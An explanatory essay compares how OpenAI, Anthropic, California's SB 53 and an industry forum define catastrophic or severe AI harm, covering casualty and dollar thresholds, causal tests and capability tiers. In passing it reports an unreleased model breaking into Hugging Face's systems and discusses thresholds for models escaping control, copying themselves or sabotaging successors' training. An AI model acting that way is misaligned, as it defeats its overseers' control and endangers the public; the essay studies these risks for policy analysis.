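# How AI risk frameworks define catastrophic and severe harm

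## What a severity definition specifies

Advanced AI models could help people kill on a large scale, for instance with a biological weapon, or could do great damage without anyone directing them. The companies that build these models have written policies to prevent the gravest of such harms, and governments have begun to write laws. Their thresholds for the gravest harms differ widely. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which covers the company's most capable models, applies the term "severe harm" when thousands of people die or suffer grave injuries, or when economic damage reaches hundreds of billions of dollars. SB 53, a California law of September 2025, sets a much lower threshold for "catastrophic risk": more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or property damage above $1 billion (unofficial copy in AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025).

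Even if "thousands" means only 2,000 and "hundreds of billions" means $200 billion, OpenAI's threshold is about forty times California's in casualties and two hundred times California's in dollars. OpenAI set its threshold high on purpose, so that the worst risks get attention in proportion to their size, and it handles many lesser harms by other means. Its figures come from version 2 of its framework, dated 15 April 2025. By August 2026 the company was rewriting the document, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*.

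### Severity and likelihood

In safety engineering, risk combines the probability of a harm with its severity, which is how bad the harm would be if it happened. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) recommends this standard definition to AI developers and notes that a safety measure can reduce either one. For example, a filter that blocks most requests for help with a pathogen reduces only the probability of an outbreak, while a stockpile of vaccine reduces only its severity.

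Combining severity with probability becomes awkward for the most extreme harms. Feakins and colleagues observe that if releasing a model carried even a negligible chance of ending humanity, the severity term would appear to be infinite, and no probability would be small enough to offset it. British safety regulation eases the problem by requiring risk to be "as low as reasonably practicable", which means that whoever is responsible for the risk must keep reducing it until the cost of the next reduction would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit.

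AI developers also have little evidence for estimating probability. Nuclear engineers can often start from historical rates of component failure. For the most advanced AI, estimates are mostly qualitative, and any numbers often come from asking experts, according to *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025), a report by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Unlike probability, severity can be defined in writing beforehand by a company or a legislature.

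### Frontier AI frameworks and capability thresholds

A frontier AI framework is a developer's published policy for assessing and managing the most serious risks of its most capable models. The first ones appeared in late 2023, when Anthropic issued its Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI issued a trial version of its Preparedness Framework. In June 2025, the Frontier Model Forum counted more than a dozen firms that had since followed, after signing voluntary commitments at a summit in Seoul. SB 53 requires a company to publish such a framework and comply with it if the company has more than $500 million in yearly revenue and trains a model using more than a set amount of computing power.

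A framework needs a capability threshold, a level of ability that triggers stronger safeguards, because evaluators can test what an unreleased model can do but not how many deaths it will cause. OpenAI derives this threshold from a threat model, an account of how someone might use a given ability to cause severe harm. For biology, the threat model leads to two thresholds. A model reaches "High" if it can give a person with basic technical training meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat, and OpenAI must then have safeguards in place before release. One way a model reaches "Critical" is by being able to help an expert develop a highly dangerous new agent. OpenAI's policy is then to stop further development until it has specified adequate safeguards.

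After a model crosses a capability threshold, the developer adds safeguards. It then makes a separate judgement about whether the residual risk, the risk that remains with those safeguards in place, is small enough to accept.

On 1 September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that the company's Astra model met the Critical threshold for cybersecurity, the first model it had placed at that level. OpenAI explained that Astra, given suitable tools and access, can find previously unknown security flaws in many well-defended systems and work out how to exploit them, without a human directing every step. The threshold concerns ability and specifies no number of casualties or sum of money. Of the framework's six High and Critical thresholds, only the Critical one for biology has a death toll ("millions") in OpenAI's description of the associated harm. The severity definition therefore affects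 the tests that evaluators run only indirectly. It helps OpenAI decide which threat models are worth writing, and experts then have to judge what level of skill each threat model implies.

### The parts of a definition

Severity definitions differ in what they count, how much of it they require, the unit over which they count it, and the causal link to the model that they require. They also differ in which kinds of event they cover and whether their figures are limits or examples.

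SB 53 counts serious injuries equally with deaths, so an accident that badly hurt 51 people and killed nobody would meet its casualty figure. The texts differ on financial harm. SB 53 counts damage to property or the loss of it, and defines property as "tangible or intangible". OpenAI counts economic damage, a wider term that would naturally include lost output and lost trade. Other harms, such as the violation of a right or the corruption of an election, can't be measured in casualties or money. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers manipulation campaigns that undermine democratic processes. OpenAI (2026) published this second policy on 28 May to explain how the company meets Californian and European requirements.

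The amount, or severity threshold, is the quantity of harm above which a harm counts as severe or catastrophic. It can be expressed in casualties, money or words. Some thresholds are exact, such as "more than 50". OpenAI's framework uses "thousands", which has no clear lower limit, so a reader cannot tell whether 1,500 deaths would qualify. In *Measurement challenges in AI catastrophic risk governance and safety frameworks*, Kasirzadeh (2024) argued that developers choose such numbers without rigorous justification, and asked why a threshold should be 10,000 deaths rather than 100,000. Choosing a number also involves deciding what a human life is worth and who has the authority to decide that.

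A threshold for total harm is hard to interpret unless the definition specifies which events count toward it. California's figures apply to "a single incident". OpenAI's definition does not specify whether the harm must come from one incident, so it could include harm that adds up over many events. However, the company narrows this by giving its closest attention only to risks whose harm would be felt immediately, or would be inevitable because nobody could feasibly remedy it.

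A severity definition can specify how much the model must contribute to the harm. SB 53 covers cases where the developer's work on the model, or its use or release of it, would "materially contribute" to the casualties or losses, so the model need not be the only cause. Anthropic's 2023 policy, as Kasirzadeh quotes it, required devastation "directly caused by an AI model" that would not have happened without it. If a terrorist learns one difficult step of an attack from a chatbot and the rest from textbooks, the chatbot may well have made a material contribution, but it would be odd to call it the direct cause. Kasirzadeh objected that the stricter wording misses long causal chains, such as an arms race that AI sets off, and disasters to which several models each contribute a little.

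A definition may also cover only certain kinds of event. California's act covers only three: a model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; a model acting without meaningful human oversight to carry out a cyberattack or do something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it; and a model escaping the control of its developer or user. A model that miscalculated drug doses and killed 60 patients would exceed the casualty threshold, but the event would probably fall outside the act because a miscalculation is neither murder nor assault.

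Finally, definitions differ in whether their figures are limits or examples. The figures in SB 53 are limits, and 50 casualties fall one short of its threshold. Anthropic's 2023 text introduced its figures with "for example". OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework covers foreseeable and material risks of severe harm, "including" those of more than 50 fatalities or $1 billion in property losses from one incident. A harm below an illustrative figure may still count, which makes the definition more flexible but also harder to hold anyone to.

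### One cyberattack, four answers

Whether an incident meets a severity definition can depend on the definition's less obvious parts. In a hypothetical case, a model running without human supervision breaks into 100 firms, and each firm loses $20 million. The total loss is $2 billion, twice California's $1 billion threshold.

SB 53 defines a "critical safety incident" but not a "single incident". If a model broke into a hundred firms and caused $20 million in damage at each, lawyers could argue either that this was one incident or that it was a hundred. Most people would call it one if the model used a single flaw in software that all the firms share, over a single weekend. If it went from firm to firm for six months and found a different way into each, there is a fair case for counting a hundred incidents, each causing a fiftieth of the damage the law requires.

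The $20 million might consist of $8 million in stolen money and wrecked equipment and $12 million in sales that the firm missed while its systems were down. The stolen money and the equipment are property. It is much less clear whether missed sales are a "loss of property", even with intangible property included, and a court might have to decide.

| | All losses count | Only stolen money and equipment count |
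|---|---|---|
| One incident | $2 billion: above the line | $800 million: below |
| A hundred incidents | $20 million each: below | $8 million each: below |

The attack meets California's definition of catastrophic on one of four readings, although the facts are the same in each. If a criminal gang had steered the model at every step, the clause on unsupervised cyberattacks would not apply, and the attack would fall outside the act however large the losses, unless the model had also escaped someone's control. These distinctions matter little under OpenAI's definition. "Economic damage" should cover the missed sales, but $2 billion is about one per cent of $200 billion, the least that "hundreds of billions" could mean.

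### What depends on the definition

A severity definition most directly affects which risks a company watches. OpenAI most closely watches its "Tracked Categories", abilities that it measures at every release the framework covers. One of the five tests for a category is a plausible route to severe harm as the company defines it. The others are a causal pathway, a way to measure the ability, an outcome that was out of reach without frontier AI, and the immediacy or irreversibility already mentioned. In April 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion from the categories. It said that the framework serves a specific definition of severe harms and that persuasion did not fit the criteria. It would instead address persuasion through limits on political campaigning and lobbying and through investigations of misuse. Fortune (2025) reported the change along with others that loosened the policy.

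In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the blogger thezvi called OpenAI's case for no longer tracking persuasion "entirely unpersuasive". The first version of the framework had described a Critical level at which a model could convince almost anyone to act on a belief, and he did not accept that the need for a wider response from society excused OpenAI from tracking this risk. He has a point about severity, since a model that persuasive could very likely cause harm on the scale OpenAI sets. The decision is easier to defend on the tests of measurability and immediacy. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework of 2026 lists harmful manipulation among its four risk categories, so manipulation now falls under one of the company's definitions but not the other. OpenAI calls its approach to this category exploratory and expects to rely more on monitoring after release than on tests before it.

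With a high threshold, a fault can also be overlooked while its consequences are small. Some safety researchers define catastrophe as billions of dollars in damage or thousands of deaths. Feakins and colleagues consider a model whose training has given it a subtly wrong goal, a well-known hazard. They ask whether the goal becomes a hazardous event only when the harm reaches that threshold, and who decides.

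Reporting duties also depend partly on the definition. Under SB 53, a developer has 15 days from discovering a critical safety incident to report it to California's Office of Emergency Services. Such incidents include harm from a catastrophic risk that has come true, which is where the threshold of 50 casualties or $1 billion applies, but a loss of control that injures one person must also be reported. The definition has more effect on which risk assessments developers must share. Large developers must regularly send the same office summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from models they use internally, but they need not include dangers that fall short of the definition.

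A severity definition also determines what a statement such as "the risk is low" means. Strictly, the statement is about the probability of harm above the definition's threshold, and raising the threshold can only reduce that probability. Suppose experts put the chance of a model contributing to a disaster at 1 in 100 for more than 50 casualties and 1 in 5,000 for more than 2,000. A developer using the higher threshold could honestly call the risk low, but a reader who had California's threshold in mind would be misled. The Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that developers share no standard quantitative definition, and its own description of large-scale economic damage, "tens of billions of dollars", matches neither OpenAI's figure nor California's.

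The difference matters legally in California because SB 53 forbids developers to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith. OpenAI warns in the Frontier Governance Framework that its older policy may define catastrophic risk differently. Even a company that doesn't intend to mislead anyone has an incentive to set a high threshold. Kasirzadeh warned that a developer might argue for a higher fatality threshold so that its system would fall into a lower risk class and avoid stricter rules.

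## OpenAI's two thresholds for severe harm

OpenAI uses "severe harm" to mean thousands of casualties in its Preparedness Framework but as few as 51 deaths in its Frontier Governance Framework. Yet both frameworks sort models by almost the same descriptions of what a model can do.

### From "many individuals" to "thousands"

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, dated 18 December 2023, defined "catastrophic risk" in a footnote as any risk that could result in hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage or "the severe harm or death of many individuals". It did not specify how many individuals counted as "many". The definition included existential risk but was not limited to it.

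Sixteen months later, in version 2, OpenAI kept the dollar figure, changed "many individuals" to "thousands of people" and left out existential risk. It also replaced the term "catastrophic risk" with "severe harm", which in 2023 had described what happens to a single victim. The 2025 footnote is clearer because it describes only the size of the harm, whereas the 2023 footnote defined a risk by what it "could" lead to and so mixed likelihood with size. In an appendix on governance, OpenAI still asks its safety advisers to weigh evidence about "catastrophic risk", without defining the term.

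Changing "many" to "thousands" in April 2025 may have raised the threshold, depending on what "many" meant. In ordinary speech, an air crash that kills 200 people kills many, so 200 deaths could fairly have met the 2023 threshold but fell short of the new one. However, OpenAI may have meant thousands all along, since it put "many individuals" next to a sum of money that only an enormous disaster would reach.

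OpenAI did not explain the change. None of the twelve entries in version 2's change log mentions the new definition, and *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the post that introduced version 2, refers to severe harm repeatedly without giving a figure. OpenAI's only stated reason for a high threshold is that attention should be proportional to the size of the harm. This is sensible, since a safety team can follow only a few risks closely, but it would support a threshold of 500 deaths or 50,000 equally well. It also relies on the company's other safety measures to deal with an attack that kills 300.

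With Version 2 in 2025, OpenAI also began using the definition and the figures in its footnote to help decide what to track. In 2023, it had chosen its categories as "tripwires" for any catastrophic scenario it could reasonably envision. One of these was persuasion, which it rated High if a model could "dramatically affect elections and democratic outcomes", a harm that nobody can count in deaths or dollars.

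### The 2026 definition

OpenAI wrote its May 2026 Frontier Governance Framework as both the published framework that SB 53 requires and the public summary that the European Union's code of practice calls for. The framework's definition uses SB 53's figures of more than 50 fatalities or $1 billion of "property damages or losses" in a single incident.

OpenAI's paraphrase leaves out the serious injuries that the statute counts. If a model helped someone release a toxic gas that killed 10 people and put 200 in intensive care, the event would exceed the statute's casualty figure but fall well short of OpenAI's. OpenAI's wording on financial harm may be broader than the statute's, since a reader could take "losses" to include missed sales.

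The omission of injuries probably makes no legal difference, because elsewhere in the governance framework OpenAI commits to managing catastrophic risks "as defined under" the Californian act, and its own figures are only examples. The omission is more likely to be loose drafting than an attempt to narrow the duty. But anyone who relies on OpenAI's document for the threshold, including its employees, would learn a narrower one than the law sets.

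OpenAI warns that the Preparedness Framework "may" define catastrophic risk differently, but the framework had already used a far higher threshold for 13 months. The company attributes the difference to the framework's purpose, which is to advance the science of managing severe risks and to reflect OpenAI's own evolving practices. OpenAI also says the framework covers situations in which its practices go beyond what the law requires. Its commitment to halt development of Critical models is one example. However, the voluntary framework sets a much higher threshold for the size of harm than the law does.

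### The size of the gap

The 40-fold and 200-fold gaps between OpenAI's older figures and California's assume that "thousands" and "hundreds of billions" are strict plurals. People also use these expressions loosely for any four-figure number, or for any sum from $100 billion up. That is the lowest reading the words will bear, and it gives:

- 1,000 ÷ 50 = 20 times in lives
- $100 billion ÷ $1 billion = 100 times in money

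So the gap is at least 20-fold in lives and 100-fold in dollars, though the two documents count casualties slightly differently. The Preparedness Framework includes grave injuries as well as deaths, while the governance framework includes only deaths. If an attack gravely injures ten people for each one it kills, 1,000 casualties include about 91 deaths, less than twice the governance framework's 50. An attack that killed 40 people and gravely injured 1,500 would meet the lowest reading of the Preparedness Framework's threshold without reaching 50 deaths.

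The single-incident rule can also reverse which threshold is lower. Thirty separate attacks that each kill 40 people cause 1,200 deaths, but none kills more than 50. The governance framework's figure would cover none of these attacks, while the Preparedness Framework's could cover them all together. Repeated attacks are also among OpenAI's concerns in biology, where it associates the High threshold with a greater "likelihood and frequency" of terrorism. For a single disaster with many deaths, though, the governance framework's threshold is far lower.

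### Nearly identical capability tiers

The governance framework sorts models into three tiers for cyberattacks and three for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Tier 1 is for models that add little to what is publicly available. The wording of Tiers 2 and 3 shows that they correspond to High and Critical in the Preparedness Framework. The table summarizes each description, beginning with the 2023 beta.

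| Level | Beta, December 2023 | Preparedness Framework, April 2025 | Governance framework, May 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology: High, or Tier 2 | The model enables an expert to develop a new threat, or helps a person with basic training to create a threat | The model helps a person with a basic technical background to create a known threat | Same as 2025 |
| Biology: Critical, or Tier 3 | The model enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, helps anyone at all to create a known one, or completes the production cycle without human intervention | The model enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the production cycle without human intervention | Same as 2025 |
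| Cyber: High, or Tier 2 | The model develops valuable exploits against well-defended targets on its own, or carries out an attack from a detailed plan | The model removes bottlenecks to scaling up attacks, for instance by automating them against "reasonably hardened targets" | Same as 2025, but the model must give "substantial capability uplift to small organizations" |
| Cyber: Critical, or Tier 3 | The model finds and exploits unknown flaws "across all software projects", or devises and executes new kinds of attack from a general goal | The model finds and exploits unknown flaws in "many hardened real-world critical systems", or devises and executes new kinds of attack from a general goal | Same as 2025 |

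In biology, High and Tier 2 differ only in the quotation marks around the word "novice", and Critical and Tier 3 are identical. In cyber, Tier 3 differs from Critical by an article and a hyphen. The only substantive change is the phrase about small organizations in the cyber Tier 2. If it has any effect, it makes the tier slightly harder to reach, since a model that helped only a large state agency might no longer qualify. A lower severity threshold should, if anything, make the tier easier to reach.

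In both the Preparedness Framework and the newer governance framework, OpenAI says that its tiers describe abilities that "could meaningfully increase risk of severe harm". The wording is the same, but the harm may be 20 times smaller in the governance framework. In the Preparedness Framework, a column beside each threshold describes the harm that the ability could lead to. The governance framework gives examples of the ability there instead, so a reader cannot see how OpenAI connects Tier 2 to 50 deaths.

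### Whether the tiers should depend on the figure

OpenAI acknowledged the reuse when it announced the governance framework, calling the Preparedness Framework "the foundation" of its approach and explaining that the new document applies relevant parts of it. This leaves open whether descriptions written with thousands of deaths in mind also work for 50 deaths.

They may well work, because a description of an ability doesn't specify a number of victims. If a model can guide a novice through making a known pathogen, the death toll will depend on the pathogen, the place and how quickly doctors notice, and it could be five or 50,000. A company that feared either outcome would want safeguards in place at the same point. OpenAI's conduct fits this view. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out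 Critical cyber capabilities in its Astra model. The company based this on several days of internal evaluations and on expert assessments of what the model could do.

Between 2023 and 2025, OpenAI made Critical harder to reach in biology, by removing the clause about anyone creating a known threat, and easier to reach in cyber, by replacing "all software projects" with "many" critical systems. A single change to the casualty figure is unlikely to explain both, which also suggests that OpenAI does not simply calculate its capability thresholds from its severity threshold.

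However, OpenAI derives its capability thresholds from threat models of severe harm. A definition of severe harm that requires a twentieth as many casualties would therefore call for new threat models, which might lead to lower capability thresholds. In the governance framework, OpenAI states that it estimates the severity and probability of biological, cyber and loss-of-control risks, but it includes none of the estimates. The capability thresholds have the same wording under both definitions, which would be very unlikely if OpenAI had developed new threat models.

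Four cases show where the lower figure could matter:

- **A weak new agent.** In 2023 OpenAI rated a model High if it enabled an expert to develop any new threat, because even a weak one was "a leading indicator for catastrophic new threats". The 2025 text dropped this clause. An agent that killed 300 people would fall below the Preparedness Framework's severity threshold and far above 50, yet the governance framework did not bring the clause back. In practice, a model with this ability could probably also help a novice with a known agent, and so would reach Tier 2 anyway.
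- **Chemical weapons.** OpenAI gives priority to biological tests because biological weapons could do more harm, and the 2025 framework uses the results as indicators for chemical ability too. When the threshold is thousands of deaths, this makes sense. With a threshold of 50, a chemical attack in a crowded station would easily count, and a model could be better at chemistry than its biology scores suggest.
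- **Radiological weapons.** SB 53 covers these, but neither Tier 2 nor Tier 3 mentions them. OpenAI's reasons for doing less here are that much of the knowledge is classified and that fissile material is hard to get. Those are good reasons in the case of a nuclear bomb. They apply less to a device that spreads ordinary radioactive material, which might kill few people but could plausibly make $1 billion of property unusable.
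- **Attacks on poorly defended systems.** Tier 2 refers to "reasonably hardened targets". A model that could automate attacks only on badly protected systems might stay in Tier 1, which includes help with known methods of attack and with campaigns against several organizations. Such a campaign is unlikely to cost $100 billion, but $1 billion is much easier to imagine.

The reused tiers are therefore probably adequate for the danger OpenAI emphasizes most, a novice using a known pathogen. They are less convincing for chemical and radiological weapons and crude cyberattacks, where the difference between 50 deaths and thousands, or between $1 billion and $100 billion, changes which abilities warrant concern.

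OpenAI could make up for this when it decides whether to accept the residual risk. Under the governance framework, it considers "the scale and probability of harm" in that decision and includes a safety margin. The company also assumes a model has crossed a threshold if it cannot rule this out. A reviewer could therefore hold back a Tier 1 model that seemed likely to help kill 60 people. But OpenAI does not publish what probability of 50 deaths, or of thousands, it would accept, so outsiders cannot tell whether the lower figure has ever changed a decision.

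### The rewrite announced in August 2026

OpenAI announced on 18 August 2026 that it was revising the Preparedness Framework, according to Axios's *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). One of OpenAI's unreleased models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and Astra seemed to be approaching the Critical threshold. Much of the framework dates from 2023, The Free Press Journal noted in *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*.

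OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explains that the company wanted the revision to bring together its monitoring, alignment and security measures across training and release, and to take better account of what future models can do and where they run. OpenAI did not propose a new severity figure. The emphasis on safeguards is understandable, since the 2025 text gives detailed examples of safeguards for High models but none for Critical ones.

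OpenAI wrote in its 2025 framework that it expected to update the document again before any of its models became Critical. It had not done so when it classed Astra as Critical on 1 September, and its announcement still linked to the April 2025 version. By then OpenAI had tightened its practices by isolating research systems from the internet and monitoring more of its training runs, but it had not yet added these changes to the framework.

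As of early December 2026, OpenAI does not appear to have published a new Preparedness Framework. In late September, its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* offered early guidelines for safety cases, which are structured, evidence-backed arguments about the risk of a training run. The company was still "working on a framework to codify these practices". CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reported that OpenAI gave another model, GPT-6 Cyber, a Critical rating on 5 November, so the 2025 levels remained in use. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on 18 November, describes a safety review at each stage from training to release.

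OpenAI's latest proposal is a set of thresholds for the whole industry. On 30 November it suggested limiting how far AI may surpass human abilities and requiring developers to show adequate safeguards before they build anything more powerful, according to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). The first threshold would depend on whether a developer can reliably monitor its model. One proposed measure is perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts the next piece of text. A common scale like this would make it easier to compare models across companies, but it would not define how many deaths make a harm severe.

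## Anthropic's changing definition of catastrophic risk

Anthropic's definition of catastrophic risk has become less exact. Its first policy gave figures and a strict causal test, and its current policy has neither. OpenAI, by contrast, made its severity threshold more exact by replacing "many individuals" with "thousands".

### The 2023 definition

The first version of the Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on 19 September 2023, defined catastrophic risks as "large-scale devastation" that an AI model directly causes and that would not have occurred without it (Anthropic, 2023). The examples were thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, the same magnitudes that OpenAI adopted for severe harm in April 2025. Anthropic wrote of "events" of this size, so harm that built up over many small attacks probably didn't count. Anthropic also wrote that the worst catastrophes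 could be much larger.

The causal test had two parts. First, the damage had to be direct. Anthropic excluded "broader societal processes where AI may play an indirect role", which it considered important but outside the policy's scope. Deaths would count if a model escaped its developer's control and cut the power to hospitals, but not if they occurred in riots after AI put millions of people out of work.

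Second, the harm had to depend on the model. Lawyers call this a "but-for" test, and it is hard to apply to a single attack. Suppose a group has a 10 per cent chance of carrying out a mass poisoning with textbooks and search engines, and a 30 per cent chance if it also has a chatbot. The chatbot triples the risk, but if the attack succeeds, nobody can show that the group needed the chatbot, because one in three of the successes would have happened anyway. A company deciding whether to release a model needs to know how much the model raises the risk, which it can at least try to estimate beforehand.

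Rival models complicate the test further. If the group could have obtained the same help from another company's chatbot, the attack did not depend on either model, so on a literal reading neither caused a catastrophe. When Anthropic set its AI Safety Levels, which are tiers of safeguards based on a model's abilities, it avoided this result by comparing each model with a baseline that excluded other companies' language models. It reasoned that a catastrophic risk from another company's model would not make the same risk acceptable from its own.

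The strict wording limited the policy less than it first appears. In practice, Anthropic used a looser test to decide which models needed stronger safeguards. A model reached the third safety level, ASL-3, if access to it would "substantially increase the risk" of deliberate catastrophe, for instance by making an attack cheaper. The chatbot that tripled the risk would probably qualify if the poisoning could kill thousands. A model could also reach ASL-3 by showing early signs that it could copy itself and survive without human help, even if this wasn't tied to any particular harm. Anthropic also named misuse first among the sources of catastrophic risk, although a person who releases a pathogen causes the deaths more directly than the model that gave advice.

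### From figures to "plain meaning"

Version 2.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, released in October 2024, introduced capability thresholds, each paired with required safeguards. Version 2.2 (2025) opens with a commitment not to train or deploy models "capable of causing catastrophic harm" unless safeguards keep the risks acceptable. That commitment depends heavily on what "catastrophic" means, but the thresholds determined which safeguards a model needed.

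In March 2025, version 2.1 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy added a threshold for models that could substantially help the weapons programmes of moderately resourced states. Anthropic's summary of the change specifies who would receive the help, but not how many people the weapons might kill. Version 2.2, two months later, changed only which company insiders the ASL-3 security standard had to guard against.

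Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, no longer included the figures. In its first footnote, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) reserves "catastrophic risk" for the gravest outcomes that advanced AI could cause, such as threats to humanity's existence or the "fundamental destabilization of global systems". Anthropic says it uses the term "in its plain meaning" and addresses statutory definitions, such as the one in SB 53, in separate documents. The policy's change log, which covers nine versions, does not explain why Anthropic removed the figures.

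The plain meaning of "catastrophic" and the two examples point to different levels of harm. Most people would call a ferry sinking that drowned 200 passengers a catastrophe, but it would not destabilize any global system. The examples suggest that Anthropic means something far worse, though the words "such as" leave the lower limit open. An attack that killed 5,000 people in one city would have matched the 2023 examples. Under the 2026 footnote, readers could disagree about whether it counts, because it would obviously be a catastrophe but the rest of the world would carry on much as before.

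Anthropic also widened the definition by dropping the causal test. One of version 3.0's four capability thresholds covers AI systems that could commit sabotage that makes "a later global catastrophe" much more likely, for example by interfering with their successors' training. Another covers systems that could speed up research enough to upset the global balance of power. In both cases, any deaths might come years later and result from many other people's decisions. In 2023, Anthropic would probably have treated much of this harm as indirect. The new thresholds therefore partly address Kasirzadeh's objection about long causal chains.

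The definition matters less now than in 2023, when Anthropic committed to pause training or delay release if its safeguards fell behind. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, explain that the company dropped the pause commitment and turned some of its stricter safeguards into recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic argued that the old policy had given it a reason not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, since doing so could trigger costly safeguards or a pause. It would have had the same reason to read "catastrophic" narrowly, since that would also have postponed those measures. Anthropic has less to gain from a narrow reading now that crossing a threshold has milder consequences.

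Anthropic now publishes a Risk Report every three to six months in place of the pause commitment. The policy requires each report to give the criteria for choosing which catastrophic risks the company assesses. These criteria could partly serve as a definition, since they show outsiders which scenarios Anthropic takes seriously, even without a numerical lower limit.

### COVID-19 as a unit of severity

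Version 3.0 is more specific about severity in its two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model crosses the lower threshold, which covers "non-novel" weapons, if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain and use weapons "with serious potential for catastrophic damages". The higher threshold covers novel weapons whose potential damage is "far beyond those of past catastrophes such as COVID-19".

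The lower threshold is hard to reconcile with the first footnote because it covers chemical as well as biological weapons. A known agent such as smallpox could plausibly destabilize global systems, but it is hard to imagine a few science graduates doing so with a known nerve gas. "Catastrophic" therefore probably includes less severe harm here than the footnote's examples suggest. This reading is also safer, because safeguards would then apply to an attack that might kill thousands.

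Version 3.3 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* revised the higher threshold on 26 May 2026 "to better track the threat model of concern", according to the change log in version 3.4 (2026). Version 3.4 took effect on 8 July 2026 and appears to be the latest. None of its five listed changes concerns chemical or biological weapons.

The revision lowered the required severity, so the weapons now need only the potential for consequences "comparable to or worse than" those of COVID-19. That is still a lot of harm, because the pandemic killed millions of people. If "comparable" starts at one million deaths, it is 20,000 times California's threshold of 50. "Consequences" may also include economic and social disruption, so a weapon that killed fewer people but shut down much of the world might count.

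At the same time, Anthropic raised the level of ability a model needs to cross the threshold. Under version 3.0, a model had to "significantly help" a threat actor, such as a team with experts and moderate resources. Now it must be able to replace the scarce expertise that is the main barrier to developing such weapons. Anthropic describes a team with millions of dollars and the support of recent PhDs from leading programmes. The model crosses the threshold if this team could use it to design and deploy an agent from start to finish without recruiting the specialist it would otherwise need, one of perhaps a few hundred world leaders in the field.

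The two changes work in opposite directions, so the new threshold is neither simply stricter nor simply looser:

| What the model can do for an expert team | Weapon far worse than COVID-19 | Weapon about as bad as COVID-19 |
|---|---|---|
| Help significantly, without replacing the scarce specialist | Crosses the February threshold only | Crosses neither |
| Replace the scarce specialist | Crosses both | Crosses the May threshold only |

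The troubling case is in the top left cell. A model that made a team of experts much more likely to succeed with a weapon far worse than COVID-19 would have crossed the threshold in February, but might not cross it now if the team still needed a specialist for one stage. Anthropic may have decided that almost any capable model helps experts to some degree, which would make "significantly help" hard to test. The new wording gives evaluators a clearer question, but a model has to be more dangerous to cross the threshold.

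The word "otherwise" also brings back something like the but-for test of 2023. Anthropic explains the word with the example of a world that has only the best AI models of 2023. With a fixed baseline, a developer can't excuse a series of models that together add a lot of danger by arguing that each one adds little to last year's.

Anthropic's own plans change less from the lower threshold to the higher one than its recommendations to the industry do. At the lower threshold, it promises to maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections, which include automated filters on what users ask and what the model answers. At the higher threshold, it promises to apply protections at least as strong to a wider range of uses, and to share the most worrying routes to such weapons with policymakers. It recommends a much more demanding standard for the industry at the higher threshold, which is that developers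 should be able to argue convincingly that even well-funded attackers would not become significantly more likely to cause such harm. Meeting that standard would probably require security against theft by states.

### The compliance framework and the policy proposal

The separate document for SB 53 is the Frontier Compliance Framework. Anthropic published it on 19 December 2025, before the law took effect on 1 January, and was the first major AI company to detail such a plan, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025). Anthropic said in its announcement that the framework sorts models into capability tiers and covers how the company responds to safety incidents and protects model weights, the files that contain a trained model. The announcement gives no casualty or dollar figure, but California's figures apply to Anthropic regardless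 of what the framework says.

Six months later, Anthropic made recommendations to lawmakers, mainly in the US federal government. In its *Advanced AI Framework*, Anthropic (2026) defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model's development, storage, use or deployment by a developer will "materially contribute to significant death, injury, or damage". The wording follows SB 53 closely but omits its numerical thresholds, which leaves "significant" undefined. However, a footnote recommends a definition "in line with" California's.

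The three documents also cover different risks:

| | Responsible Scaling Policy, version 3.4 | Frontier Compliance Framework, as announced | Advanced AI Framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Voluntary | Written to comply with SB 53 and other rules | Proposal to lawmakers |
| Biological weapons | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Chemical weapons | Yes | Yes | Not a listed category |
| Radiological and nuclear weapons | No threshold | Yes | Not a listed category |
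| Cyberattacks | No threshold | Yes | Yes |
| Sabotage or loss of control | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Automated research | Yes | Not mentioned | Yes |

Version 3.0 of the Responsible Scaling Policy removed radiological and nuclear risks. It also removed references to cyber operations, which Anthropic had been assessing but had not made a formal category. Williams and Freund note that Anthropic didn't explain the removal, and suggest that it may now think these risks are unlikely to cause catastrophic harm.

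The high severity threshold could fully explain the omission of radiological weapons, since such a weapon might kill few people. It can't explain the removal of nuclear weapons, because a nuclear war would destabilize global systems. Anthropic would have to believe that AI adds little to the danger of nuclear war. The omission of cyberattacks is even harder to explain, because Anthropic's June proposal included offensive cyber operations among the risks where "the potential harm is severe, difficult to reverse" and plausibly enabled by advanced AI in the near term.

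### One term for several levels of harm

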